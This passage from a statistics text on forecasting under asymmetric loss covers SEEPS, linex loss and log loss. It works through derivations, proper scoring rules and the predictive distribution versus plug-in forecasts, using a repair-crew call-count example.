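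Taggart and Loveday found a less visible case in weather forecasting. Meteorologists widely use SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space) to compare rain forecasts from physics-based and machine-learning models. This score belongs to a family built from penalties for misses and false alarms, but its penalty for a miss at each threshold is the long-run probability that rainfall at that place is at or below the threshold. It therefore penalises a miss more where the event is rare. This is meant to give every constant forecast the same expected score, so that nobody can gain by always forecasting rain or always forecasting no rain.

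As a side effect, the best forecast depends on the local climate as well as on the predictive distribution. Suppose the chance of more than 10 mm of rain tomorrow is 20% at two places, and that such days make up 5% of all days at the dry place and 40% at the wet one. At the dry place, the loss is 0.95 for a miss and 0.05 for a false alarm, so the expected loss is 0.04 for forecasting more than 10 mm and 0.19 for forecasting less. At the wet place, the losses are 0.60 and 0.40, and the expected losses are 0.32 and 0.12. The best forecast is therefore above 10 mm at the dry place and below it at the wet one, although the chance of heavy rain is the same. In Taggart and Loveday's experiments with identical predictive distributions, SEEPS could favour substantially wetter forecasts in dry climates and substantially drier ones in wet climates. A modeller who tunes a system to improve its SEEPS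 score may therefore be changing which number it reports without improving its predictive distribution.

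## The best single number under linex loss

Under the unequal linear loss, the tenth missed call costs the company as much as the first. Many costs accelerate instead. A crew that is one call short can work late, but a crew that is six short may lose customers for good, while each idle engineer costs the same day's wage. Linex loss, short for linear-exponential, describes costs that grow steadily in one direction and explosively in the other. For a forecast d and an outcome y it is

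L(d, y) = b[exp(a(d − y)) − a(d − y) − 1]

The number b is positive and sets the scale, and a, which can be any number except zero, sets the shape. (Earlier formulas used a for the forecast. The linex literature reserves the letter for the shape, so the forecast is d from here on.)

| Forecast minus outcome | Loss, a = 1 | Loss, a = −1 | Loss, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.05 | 16.09 | 0.041 |
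| −1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.0048 |
| +1 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.0052 |
| +3 | 16.09 | 2.05 | 0.050 |

When a is positive, a forecast that is too high has a larger loss than one that is too low by the same amount. When a is negative, the reverse is true. The size of a determines how lopsided the loss is. For small x, exp(x) is close to 1 + x + x²/2, so for small a the loss is close to ba²(d − y)²/2, which is squared error times a constant. The losses in the last column of the table are already nearly symmetric. The value of a also depends on the units, so a shape of 1 per call is a shape of 12 per dozen calls.

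Hal Varian introduced linex loss in 1975 for property tax assessment. Valuing a house too low loses revenue roughly in proportion to the error, but valuing it too high may provoke an appeal. For flood levels, underestimates are the more dangerous error, and *Focused Information Criteria* (2026) gives them as a case for negative a. The paper selects among statistical models by estimating each model's linex risk for the one quantity of interest, so the preferred model can change depending on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse.

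### Deriving the forecast

Write m for the mean of the predictive distribution. Since exp(a(d − Y)) is exp(ad) times exp(−aY), the posterior expected loss of a forecast d is

b[exp(ad) E exp(−aY) − a(d − m) − 1]

Its rate of change with d is ab[exp(ad) E exp(−aY) − 1]. Setting this to zero gives the Bayes forecast:

d* = −(1/a) log E exp(−aY)

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. The forecast does not depend on the scale b. Zellner derives it the same way in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* (1986).

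The expected loss at d* is ab(m − d*). Any other forecast d raises it by b[exp(a(d − d*)) − a(d − d*) − 1], which is the linex loss d would incur if the outcome were d*. Squared error has the same property, since a forecast other than the mean raises the expected loss by its squared distance from the mean.

Linex loss is also QLIKE, the loss from the previous section that econometricians use for variances, with exp(−ay) as the outcome and exp(−ad) as the forecast. The best forecast under QLIKE is the mean, so exp(−ad*) must be the mean of exp(−aY), which gives the same formula for d*.

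If the predictive distribution is normal with mean m and variance v, the average of exp(−aY) is exp(−am + a²v/2), and the forecast becomes

d* = m − av/2

The company moves its forecast away from the side where errors cause larger losses, by an amount proportional to the variance. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the adjustment, whereas it only doubles it under the unequal linear loss. The minimum expected loss is ba²v/2, compared with b[exp(a²v/2) − 1] if the company forecasts the mean. Forecasting the mean gives an expected loss about 5% above the minimum when a²v/2 is 0.1, and more than three times the minimum when it is 2.

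### Parameter uncertainty moves the forecast

For the repair crew, the average of exp(−aY) under the predictive distribution is [0.8 / (1 − 0.2e^(−a))]⁶. With a = 1, which penalises forecasts that are too high more heavily, the Bayes forecast is 0.88 calls. With a = −1 it is 3.37, more than twice the mean of 1.5. That forecast has an expected loss of 1.87 (with b = 1), compared with 5.48 for forecasting the mean.

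The normal formula would have given 0.56 and 2.44. Both are too low because the crew's distribution has a long right tail, which the mean and variance do not fully describe.

The plug-in forecast, which treats θ as exactly 1.5, also does badly under linex loss. Under squared error, that assumption misstated the expected loss but gave the right forecast. Under linex, a company that knew θ would forecast θ(1 − e^(−a))/a, which for θ = 1.5 is 0.95 when a = 1 and 2.58 when a = −1. The correct forecasts are further from the mean in both cases. When a = −1, forecasting 2.58 gives an expected loss of 2.28, about a fifth more than the minimum.

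Uncertainty about the rate changes the forecast because the company has to average exp(−aY) rather than Y itself, and that average is a curved function of the rate. With a = −1, the disastrous days that high rates would bring get far more weight in the average than the quiet days that low rates would bring. In the normal case, the predictive variance v is the sum of the outcome noise σ² and the parameter uncertainty τ², so the noise moves the forecast by −aσ²/2 and the uncertainty moves it by a further −aτ²/2.

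If the crew had received 40 calls over 30 days, its mean forecast would be 1.35 and its linex forecast with a = −1 would be 2.40. The plug-in forecast would be 2.33, so uncertainty about the rate would add only 0.07 of a call, compared with 0.79 after three days.

*Invariant Measures as Estimators* (2026) proves that, in general, parameter estimates under linex and squared error have the same target and differ only by a second-order term, which shrinks faster than the estimation error. A statistician with plenty of data who wants only the parameter can therefore nearly ignore the asymmetry. A forecaster still has to account for it, because tomorrow's outcome stays noisy however well the company knows θ.

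### When no forecast has a finite expected loss

With a = −1.7, there is no best forecast for the crew. Each additional call in the right tail multiplies the probability by a factor that falls towards 1/5 and multiplies the loss by about e^1.7, or 5.47. Probability times loss therefore grows without limit, so the expected loss is infinite whatever the company forecasts.

Every forecast has infinite expected loss once a is −log 5 (about −1.61) or lower, and the best forecast rises sharply as a approaches that limit. It is 8.2 calls at a = −1.5 and 16.7 at a = −1.6, although the predictive distribution gives a count above 16 a probability of about one in 80 million. Thirty days of data would move the limit to −log 32 (about −3.47), but no finite amount of data removes it. The plug-in forecast has no such limit, because expected loss under a Poisson distribution with a known rate is finite for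 every a. At a = −1.7, where the Bayesian expected loss is infinite, the plug-in forecast is 3.95 calls.

When the mean was infinite, we could still find a best forecast under absolute error by subtracting from the loss a term that doesn't involve the forecast. This doesn't work here. With a = −1.7, raising the forecast from any value to a higher one lowers the expected loss by an infinite amount, so there is no best forecast.

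Infinite expected loss is more common with continuous data. Suppose the observations are normal with unknown mean and variance. Under the usual priors, the predictive distribution is a Student-t, whose tails fall as a power of the distance from the centre. Linex loss grows exponentially on one side, faster than any power, so its expectation is infinite for every forecast and every nonzero a, however many observations there are.

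Most applied work treats the Student-t as normal. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, did so when predicting house prices from 133 sales, because their predictive distribution had 141 degrees of freedom, at which the two curves look almost identical. This replaces an infinite expected loss with a finite one, but the replacement is harmless in their problem. With their loss function, contributions to the expected loss start growing again only at prices more than six million dollars below zero, which have nonzero probability under the model even though house prices can't be negative.

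Another remedy is to choose a prior for the variance with a thinner tail. Fabrizi and Trivisano (2016) propose one in *Bayesian Conditional Mean Estimation in Log-Normal Linear Regression Models*, where predicting a quantity whose logarithm is normal also requires averaging the exponential of a Student-t variable. Their generalised inverse Gaussian prior has a density that falls like exp(−γ²σ²/2) when the variance σ² is large. Their argument carries over to linex. For a given σ², the average of exp(−aY) contains the factor exp(a²(1 + h)σ²/2), where hσ² is the variance due to uncertainty about the mean, so averaging over σ² gives a finite answer if γ² is greater than a²(1 + h).

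The data do not change γ from prior to posterior, so whether a Bayes forecast exists depends on an untested assumption about very large variances.

A forecaster can also limit the outcome or the loss. If the crew could receive at most 50 calls in a day, the forecast at a = −1.7 would be about 12, and with a limit of 100 it would be between 16 and 17. Pettit and Islam (2013), in *Bayesian sample size determination for the bounded linex loss function*, use a linex loss with a ceiling, which has a finite average under any distribution but usually needs simulation. One way to impose a ceiling K is to replace each loss L with L / (1 + L/K). For the crew, this gives a forecast of about 3.1 calls when K is 100 and about 4 when K is 1,000. Bounding the loss seems the better choice when a real ceiling exists, such as the cost of closing the business, because the company can then estimate K. Both remedies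 make the forecast depend on a limit, which squared error does not require.

### A dominated sample mean

The argument so far has used posterior expected loss. Linex also changes which rules survive a comparison by risk, where no prior enters. Take n observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known variance σ², and suppose a statistician wants to estimate θ. The sample mean X̄ is normal around θ with variance σ²/n. Subtract a constant c from it, set b = 1, and the risk is

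exp(a²σ²/2n − ac) + ac − 1

At c = 0, which gives the sample mean, the risk is exp(a²σ²/2n) − 1. The risk is smallest at c = aσ²/2n, where it equals a²σ²/2n. Since e^x − 1 is greater than x for every positive x, the corrected estimate has lower risk, and this holds for every θ because θ does not appear in the formula. The sample mean is therefore inadmissible under linex loss, as Zellner showed in a second 1986 article, although it is admissible under squared error.

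With four observations of variance 4 and a = 1, the sample mean has a risk of 0.65 and the corrected estimate 0.50. The gap is far larger for a forecast of the next observation, because that observation's own noise raises v to σ² + σ²/n = 5. The sample mean then has a risk of 11.2, and a forecast 2.5 lower has a risk of 2.5. Zellner's working paper gives the corresponding result for least-squares regression forecasts and credits the proof to the other article.

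The corrected estimate is the generalised Bayes rule under a flat prior on θ. Parsian (1990), in *On the Admissibility of an Estimator of a Normal Mean Vector*, recounts Javier Rojo's 1987 result on rules of the form cX̄ + k, where X̄ is the sample mean and c and k are constants. Rojo showed that such a rule is admissible if 0 ≤ c < 1, or if c = 1 and k = −aσ²/2n. Hoque, Wesolowski and Hossain (2017), in *Shrinkage estimator of regression model under asymmetric loss*, add that every other rule of this form is inadmissible, so the corrected estimate is the only admissible one with c = 1.

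Parsian showed in 1989 that the corrected mean is the only one of the admissible rules that is also minimax, meaning its worst-case risk is as low as possible. The rules with c below 1 pull every estimate towards a fixed value, so their risk has no upper limit as θ moves away from that value. They can still be better for someone with good prior information. In simple regression, Hoque and colleagues found that pulling the estimated slope towards a prior guess lowers the linex risk when the guess is close to the truth.

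When σ² is unknown, the usual estimate s² can replace it. Zellner states that the corrected rule still beats the uncorrected one. For a normal mean, this is true with three or more observations, but with two it fails when a is small. The risk is finite even though the posterior expected loss under the usual priors is infinite. This is because risk is calculated at a fixed value of σ², while the posterior gives some probability to arbitrarily large values.

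*Estimating location parameters of several exponential distributions with ordered restriction* (2025) gives estimators that improve on standard ones under linex loss when the analyst knows the order of the parameters but not their values.

### Biased forecasts that are optimal

The optimal linex forecast has a predictable error, which is −av/2 on average under a normal predictive distribution. The forecaster accepts this because errors of the same size in the other direction bring a larger loss. Under squared error, by contrast, the company using the crew's posterior-mean rule expects an error of zero, even though the rule is biased for any fixed rate other than 2 because it is pulled towards the prior.

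Economists had often tested whether forecasters were rational by checking whether their errors averaged zero. Zellner objected that this test assumes a particular loss function. A rational forecaster with linex loss should fail it, because setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero makes exp(a × error) − 1 average zero, rather than the error itself.

Zellner also rearranged the formula to estimate a from a forecaster's record, as minus twice the mean error divided by the average predictive variance. If errors average −0.5 and the variance is 2, the estimate is 0.5. The weakness of this step is that some value of a fits any average error. Zellner acknowledged that past errors alone can't separate optimal bias from irrationality or an unusual period. A sharper test is whether the bias in forecasters' records grows in proportion to the variance, as the theory predicts.

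### Where the shape parameter comes from

The most direct way to find a is to ask the person who bears the cost of the errors. Cain and Janssen asked an estate agent for the typical losses from misvaluing a house by various amounts, then fitted three loss functions to the answers. The linex fit gave a = 0.0000212 per dollar and b = 258,500. With these values, overvaluing a house by $10,000 costs about $6,200 and undervaluing it by the same amount costs about $5,400. For errors of $30,000, the costs are about $65,000 and $43,000.

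For a house with a predictive mean of $111,195, linex loss lowered the forecast by $740, unequal quadratic loss by $1,211 and unequal linear loss by $2,030. All three adjustments came from the same conversations, so the choice of formula mattered more here than the choice of prior, which changed the linex adjustment by only $55. The agent found the adjustments plausible, although the linex and quadratic ones seemed small. Forecasting the plain mean instead raised the expected linex loss by only about 1%. An asymmetric loss changes the decision substantially only when a is large relative to the typical forecast error.

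In *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting*, Tsionas estimates a from the data instead, treating exp(−loss) as a probability density for the regression errors so that a becomes one more unknown parameter. On data about firms' sales and management practices, the estimated effect of labour was 0.287 under least squares and 0.126 under linex. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) also considers error distributions suited to asymmetric losses, including linex, for combining forecasts.

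A value of a obtained from the errors describes the skewness of the data, which is part of the model, and doesn't measure what an error costs. A company with symmetric data can have very unequal costs for forecasting too high and too low, so a forecaster who wants the Bayes forecast still has to supply the loss separately.

### When the variance changes over time

Clive Granger showed in 1969 that, for normally distributed processes with a constant error variance, the best forecast under an asymmetric loss is the mean plus a constant. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, extended this to series whose variance changes, as it does in most financial data. Write the outcome as Y = m + X, where X is the deviation from the mean, and the forecast as m + c. For any loss that depends only on the error, m cancels, and the best c depends only on the distribution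 of X. If that distribution widens and narrows over time, the best correction changes with it. Under linex and normality it is −av/2, with v the variance for the period in question. (Christoffersen and Diebold define the error as outcome minus forecast, so their formula has a plus sign.)

They compared this forecast with two simpler ones: the mean, and the mean plus a constant correction based on the long-run variance. The expected losses below follow from their formulas, with a = 1, b = 1 and a long-run variance of 1.

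| Variance this period | Correction follows the variance | Constant correction | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.279 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.649 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.149 | 1.718 |

In a calm period, the constant correction gives a higher expected loss than no correction, because it lowers the forecast by 0.5 when a shift of 0.1 would be right. With these numbers, this happens whenever the variance is below about 0.48. A forecaster who allows for asymmetric loss but ignores changes in volatility can therefore do worse in calm periods than one who ignores the asymmetry.

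A series can be predictable under linex loss but unpredictable under squared error. In an earlier version of the paper, Christoffersen and Diebold (1994) illustrated this with a GARCH process, a standard model in which large shocks make further large shocks more likely. Its values are uncorrelated from one period to the next, and its best forecast under squared error never changes. But its variance can be forecast, and the best linex forecast changes with the predicted variance.

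The simple correction requires a normal distribution. For other distributions, the best c also depends on features such as skewness, as the crew's forecasts showed. When the loss and distribution give no exact formula, Christoffersen and Diebold approximate the forecast by a polynomial in the mean and variance, and choose its coefficients to minimise the average loss over a long simulated series. For linex, Anatolyev (2009), in *Dynamic modeling under linear-exponential loss*, models the average of exp(−aY) directly. The best forecast depends on the distribution only through this average, and the link between linex and QLIKE allows the model to be fitted by standard methods. Rare extreme outcomes may dominate the average, which can make it hard to estimate well from data.

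The same exponential average appears in risk-sensitive control, which Peter Whittle developed for steering systems under uncertainty. A risk-sensitive controller minimises the average of an exponential of the loss, rather than the average loss, so bad runs get more weight than their probability. Christoffersen and Diebold point out the connection and cite work by Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini on an economy whose members have risk-sensitive preferences. People in that economy can still forecast first and decide afterwards, but they have to forecast with distorted probabilities. In the normal linex case, the distortion shifts the whole distribution by −av/2, and the forecast is the mean of the shifted distribution.

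## Log loss and the full predictive distribution

Every forecast so far has used one feature of the same predictive distribution: the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error, and the average of exp(−aY) for linex. A company that doesn't know its users' loss functions can publish the whole distribution instead. The forecast is then a list of probabilities q(0), q(1), q(2) and so on, or a density if the outcome is continuous, and the loss function scores it against the outcome that occurs.

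Log loss grades it by the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

L(q, y) = −log q(y)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the forecast gave the outcome a probability of 1, the loss is zero. A probability of 1/2 costs 0.69 nats and a probability of 1/100 costs 4.61. (With densities the loss can be negative, and it depends on the unit of measurement, but the difference between two forecasts' losses does not.)

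### Why the predictive distribution is the best report

Write p(y) for the predictive distribution given the data. The posterior expected log loss of a forecast q splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

The first part is the entropy of p, which does not depend on the forecast q. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, the extra expected log loss from forecasting q when outcomes follow p.

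The divergence is never negative. The straight line t − 1 touches the curve log t at t = 1 and lies above it everywhere else, so log t ≤ t − 1. Put t = q(y)/p(y) and sum over the outcomes that have positive probability under p:

Σ p(y) log[q(y) / p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − 1 ≤ 0

The left-hand side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero and equals zero only if q(y) = p(y) for every outcome. The Bayes forecast under log loss is therefore the predictive distribution. For densities, integrals replace the sums.

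The repair crew's predictive distribution has an entropy of 1.599 nats, which is the smallest expected log loss the company can achieve with three days of data. The plug-in forecast, a Poisson distribution with the posterior mean rate of 1.5, has an expected log loss of 1.612 nats, about 0.013 higher.

The difference in loss on particular days can be much larger than that small average. The plug-in has the lower loss when the crew gets one, two or three calls, which happens on about 65% of days under the predictive distribution. It has the higher loss on days with no calls or with four or more. The predictive distribution gives five or more calls a probability of 0.033, compared with 0.019 under the plug-in. On a day with eight calls, the predictive distribution's loss is 7.05 nats and the plug-in's is 8.86. The average difference shrinks quickly with more data. After 40 calls in 30 days,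 the plug-in's average loss would be only about 0.00025 nats higher per forecast.

A worse way to plug in a value is to draw the rate at random from the posterior and treat it as the true rate. For the crew, this gives an expected log loss 0.141 nats higher than the predictive distribution does. George, Liang and Xu (2012), in *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, credit Hirotugu Akaike with the general argument, which uses Jensen's inequality. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so averaging the forecasts before taking logarithms never increases the expected log loss.

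### Strictly proper scoring rules

Log loss is one of many scoring rules, which are losses for probability forecasts. A rule is proper if reporting the distribution the forecaster believes minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. By definition, then, the Bayes forecast under any strictly proper rule is the predictive distribution. The choice among these rules affects only how they rank other forecasts.

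Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe several other scoring rules. The quadratic or Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the result, coded as 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. The continuous ranked probability score integrates, over every threshold t, the squared error of the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below t. It gives some credit for probability placed near the outcome, and it reduces to absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

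Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the company rewards a forecaster with the probability they gave to what happened, rather than its logarithm. With the crew's probabilities, an honest report earns 0.233 on average, while claiming to be certain of exactly one call earns 0.315, so the rule rewards false certainty.

Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) explain in *Proper Local Scoring Rules* that any ordinary loss function also produces a proper scoring rule. The score is the loss of the forecast that minimises expected loss under the reported distribution. For squared error, this is the squared distance between the outcome and the reported mean. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because it is the same for all distributions with the same mean. Unlike log loss, it therefore cannot distinguish the crew's predictive distribution from the plug-in distribution.

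### Aitchison's comparison with plug-in forecasts

In 1975, John Aitchison compared the risk of predictive distributions with that of plug-in forecasts, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution p(y | θ) to the forecast as the loss. Using this divergence instead of log loss subtracts the entropy of the true distribution from every rule's risk, so it does not affect comparisons between them.

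Aitchison showed that, for a proper prior, the predictive distribution minimises the risk averaged over that prior. This follows from the argument above, because minimising posterior expected loss for each data set also minimises this average. In *An Entropy-Energy Identity for Predictive Kullback-Leibler Regret in Infinitely Divisible Location Models*, Takanashi and McAlinn (2026) state more strongly that the predictive distribution dominates any plug-in estimate. Taken literally, that is false, because a forecaster who plugs in a rate of 1.5 whatever the data has zero divergence risk if the true rate is 1.5, and no predictive distribution with a spread-out prior can match that.

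Aitchison found a case of true dominance, which doesn't depend on averaging over a prior. Suppose the data are n normal observations with unknown mean θ and known variance σ², and the task is to forecast the next observation. The usual plug-in is a normal distribution centred on the sample mean x̄ with variance σ². With a flat prior on θ, the predictive distribution is also normal and centred on x̄, but its variance is σ²(1 + 1/n), because x̄ has variance σ²/n.

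To compare them, take any forecast that is normal around x̄ with variance cσ². Its divergence from the truth is

½ [log c + (σ² + (x̄ − θ)²) / (cσ²) − 1]

Over repeated data sets, (x̄ − θ)² averages σ²/n, so the risk is

½ [log c + (1 + 1/n)/c − 1]

The plug-in forecast has variance c = 1 and risk 1/(2n). The flat-prior predictive has variance c = 1 + 1/n and risk ½ log(1 + 1/n), which is the minimum over all values of c. Adding the variance of the sample mean, 1/n, to the forecast variance is therefore the best choice whatever θ is.

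If each observation consists of p independent measurements, each with its own unknown mean, the divergences add, so the risk is p/(2n) for the plug-in and (p/2) log(1 + 1/n) for the flat-prior predictive. Since log(1 + t) is less than t for every positive t, the plug-in always has the higher risk.

| Observations n | Plug-in risk, p = 1 | Flat-prior predictive risk, p = 1 | Excess of the plug-in |
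|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.203 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.144 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 5% |
| 30 | 0.0167 | 0.0164 | 2% |

The absolute gap grows with p, although the percentages stay the same. With ten observations of p = 100 measurements each, the plug-in's log loss is 0.23 nats higher per forecast.

The gap closes quickly because the two risks agree to first order. Expanding the logarithm gives 1/(2n) − 1/(4n²) and smaller terms, so the plug-in's excess is about p/(4n²). Aslan (2006), in *Asymptotically Minimax Bayes Predictive Densities*, finds the same pattern in general models with p parameters. Under regularity conditions, plug-in densities and Bayes predictive densities with any smooth positive prior all have leading risk p/(2n) and differ only at order 1/n². The case for the predictive distribution over the plug-in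 is therefore strongest when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters.

Brown, George and Xu (2008), in *Admissible Predictive Density Estimation*, prove that the flat-prior predictive is admissible in one and two dimensions. In three or more dimensions, certain shrinkage priors give lower risk for every θ.

### The observed frequency and infinite loss

For a yes-or-no outcome, the predictive distribution is a single probability, the posterior mean of the success rate, so it always matches the plug-in forecast that uses this mean. The danger is that a forecaster may plug in a poor estimate instead. The obvious estimate is the observed frequency, S/n, for S successes in n trials.

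Suppose the company forecasts whether tomorrow will bring any calls, and each of the last ten days brought at least one. The observed frequency is 10/10, so the forecast gives a day without calls a probability of zero. If such a day follows, the log loss is infinite.

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, use this example to show that the observed frequency has infinite risk for every success probability θ strictly between 0 and 1 and for every n. A run of n failures followed by a success has probability (1 − θ)ⁿθ, which is positive however large n is. If calls come on 80% of days, the chance of ten days with calls and then a quiet one is about 2%. Because the loss in that case is infinite, any positive probability of it makes the risk infinite.

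If S of the last n days had calls, the Bayes forecast under a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior is (S + 1/2)/(n + 1). After ten days, all with calls, it gives a quiet day a probability of 0.5/11 = 0.045. The loss is 3.09 nats if the next day is quiet and 0.05 if it isn't. The forecast never gives either outcome a probability below 1/(2n + 2), so its loss is at most log(2n + 2). Its risk is therefore finite everywhere, and it dominates the observed frequency.

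The dominance is due more to the weakness of the observed frequency under log loss than to this particular prior. Always forecasting 50%, whatever the data, has a risk of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so it also dominates the observed frequency. Under squared error, the observed frequency is a reasonable forecast, with risk θ(1 − θ)(1 + 1/n).

Polson and Zantedeschi also point out that the observed frequency is self-consistent. If the next success had probability S/n, the expected frequency after the next observation would be (S + S/n)/(n + 1), which equals S/n. A forecaster who trusted the rule would therefore expect no change in the forecast on average. This consistency does not prevent infinite risk, because the risk depends on the true θ.

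### Why log loss is singled out

Log loss depends only on the probability the forecast assigned to the outcome that occurred. Scoring rules with this property are called local. When there are at least three possible outcomes, log loss is the only proper local rule, apart from changes of scale and added constants.

The proof is short if the rule is smooth. Let f(q) be the loss when the forecast gave probability q to what happened, and let three outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The expected loss of a report is p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(q₃). Moving a little probability from the third outcome to the first changes it at the rate p₁f′(q₁) − p₃f′(q₃). If the rule is proper, this rate must be zero at the honest report, so

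p₁ f′(p₁) = p₃ f′(p₃)

The second outcome takes the remaining probability, so p₁ and p₃ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than one. The product x f′(x) must therefore be the same for every x. So f′(x) = −c/x for some constant c, and f(x) = −c log x plus a constant.

The argument fails with only two outcomes, because p₁ and p₃ must then sum to one. The condition links f′ at p only with f′ at 1 − p, and many functions satisfy it, including squared error, (1 − x)².

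Shuford, Albert and Massengill published the result in 1966. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, proves it without assuming that the rule is smooth. For densities, Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, used locality to show that choosing the experiment with the largest expected gain in information is a special case of maximising expected utility, if the utility meets a reasonable constraint.

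Uniqueness depends on a strict reading of "local". Parry and colleagues let the score also depend on derivatives of the density at the observed outcome, and find a large class of additional proper rules. These rules can be computed without the constant that makes the density integrate to one, which is often hard to compute.

The case for log loss depends on whether a score should be local. Bernardo argued for locality, saying that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability given to a small interval around the true value. McCutcheon supports this with an example. Someone tosses a coin, and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Two forecasters both give heads a probability of 0.7, but one thinks that if the die is rolled it has a 1/3 chance of showing six, and the other thinks 1/2. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Log loss gives both forecasters the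 same loss, but the quadratic score gives the first a loss of 0.140 and the second 0.135, a difference that comes entirely from their opinions about a roll that never happened.

Gneiting and Raftery consider Bernardo's position debatable, and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores sensitive to distance. For example, if the crew gets five calls, a forecast that put probability 0.1 on five and 0.9 on four has the same log loss as one that put 0.1 on five and 0.9 on zero, although the first would have led to much better staffing. McCutcheon's example is persuasive when the outcomes are unrelated categories. When they lie on a scale and decisions depend on the distance between them, a score such as the continuous ranked probability score can be closer to what users care about.

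Another argument for log loss is that the losses on events a forecaster treats as independent sum to the loss on their joint outcome. McCutcheon compares two forecasts of rain in New York and Tokyo, which both forecasters treat as independent. The first gives each city a probability of 1/2, and the second gives 1/3 and 4/5. It rains in both cities. The second forecaster has the lower total quadratic loss when the cities are scored separately (0.484 against 0.500), but the higher loss when the forecasts are scored on the four joint outcomes (0.844 against 0.750). The log losses are 1.386 for the first forecaster and 1.322 for the second either way, because the probability of rain in both cities is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

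### The price of small probabilities

Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that log loss makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable that then happens. He also called the rule hypersensitive. There is usually no good theoretical reason to set a probability at 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, but the choice can determine which of two theories scores better.

McCutcheon accepts that log loss gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at probability zero occurs, and defends this. A forecaster who really meant zero would accept bets against the event at any odds, and keep losing them. For forecasts above zero, the penalties are large but not absurd. If an event with a forecast probability of one in a trillion occurs, the loss is about 28 nats. Errors about tiny probabilities also add little to the expected loss. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and the forecast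 is 10⁻¹⁰, the error adds about 0.0001 nats.

This answers Selten in the long run but not in a short record. Suppose two companies each issue 1,000 forecasts, and an event occurs to which the first had given probability 10⁻¹⁰. That event adds 23 nats to the first company's total loss, or 0.023 per forecast, which is more than the crew's whole difference in loss between the predictive distribution and the plug-in. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) notes, about combining forecasters, that a single badly predicted round can bring a large loss and that often no single forecaster does well in every period.

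A result by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery recount, makes clearer whose losses log loss describes. Someone takes a precaution when the forecast probability of an event exceeds a threshold c, and pays 1 − c for a miss and c for a false alarm. Give each threshold a weight and add up the penalties over all thresholds. Equal weights produce squared error (up to a constant), and the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) produces log loss. For example, if the event happens after a forecast of r, the misses occur at every threshold above r, and their weighted total is

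∫ (1 − c) / (c(1 − c)) dc = −log r, integrating from r to 1

The weight grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. Log loss therefore puts heavy emphasis on people, perhaps insurers or dam operators, for whom the precaution costs almost nothing compared with the damage, or the reverse. A company deciding whether to roster one more engineer is not in that position, so for that decision alone a bounded score would be a better guide to which forecaster to hire.

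### Total log loss and the marginal likelihood

Suppose the company forecasts every day and updates its posterior every evening. Its total log loss over n days is

−log p(y₁) − log p(y₂ | y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) = −log p(y₁, …, yₙ)

This is the chain rule of probability with logarithms. The probability on the right, which appeared as p(x) in the proof about Bayes risk, is the marginal likelihood, or the likelihood averaged over the prior:

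p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁ | θ) ⋯ p(yₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ

The total log loss over the crew's three days equals minus the log of the marginal likelihood, which can be checked by hand. Under the company's prior, the probability of one call on the first day is 0.25. After that call, the predictive probability of no calls on the second day is 8/27, or 0.296. After the quiet second day, the predictive probability of three calls on the third is 0.066. The losses are 1.39, 1.22 and 2.72 nats, which total 5.32. The marginal likelihood, found from one integral, is 20/4096, or 0.0049, and minus its logarithm is also 5.32. If the same counts had come in another order, the daily losses would have been different, but their total would have been the same.

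Bayesians compare two models by the Bayes factor, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. By the chain rule, its logarithm is the difference between the total log losses of the models' forecasts, as I. J. Good pointed out in 1952 for models without unknown parameters. A rival who was certain from the start that the rate was 2 would have lost 5.02 nats over the three days, 0.30 less than the company. The Bayes factor is therefore 1.35 in the rival's favour. That is weak evidence, but it shows the extra loss a forecaster incurs by having to learn the rate.

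Gneiting and Raftery report that, over n forecasts, the Bayesian forecaster's total log loss is about half of log n higher per unknown parameter than the loss from the best parameter values chosen in hindsight. This extra loss grows without limit, but so slowly that the average per forecast goes to zero.

### A guarantee that needs no true model

For a finite or countable list of forecasters, a similar bound holds exactly, on every data sequence. Give forecaster i a starting weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, and let ρᵢ be the probability it gives to the whole series. The Bayesian mixture gives the series the probability ξ = Σ wᵢρᵢ. Every term in this sum is positive or zero, so ξ is at least as large as any one of them:

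ξ ≥ wᵢρᵢ, and therefore −log ξ ≤ −log ρᵢ + log(1/wᵢ)

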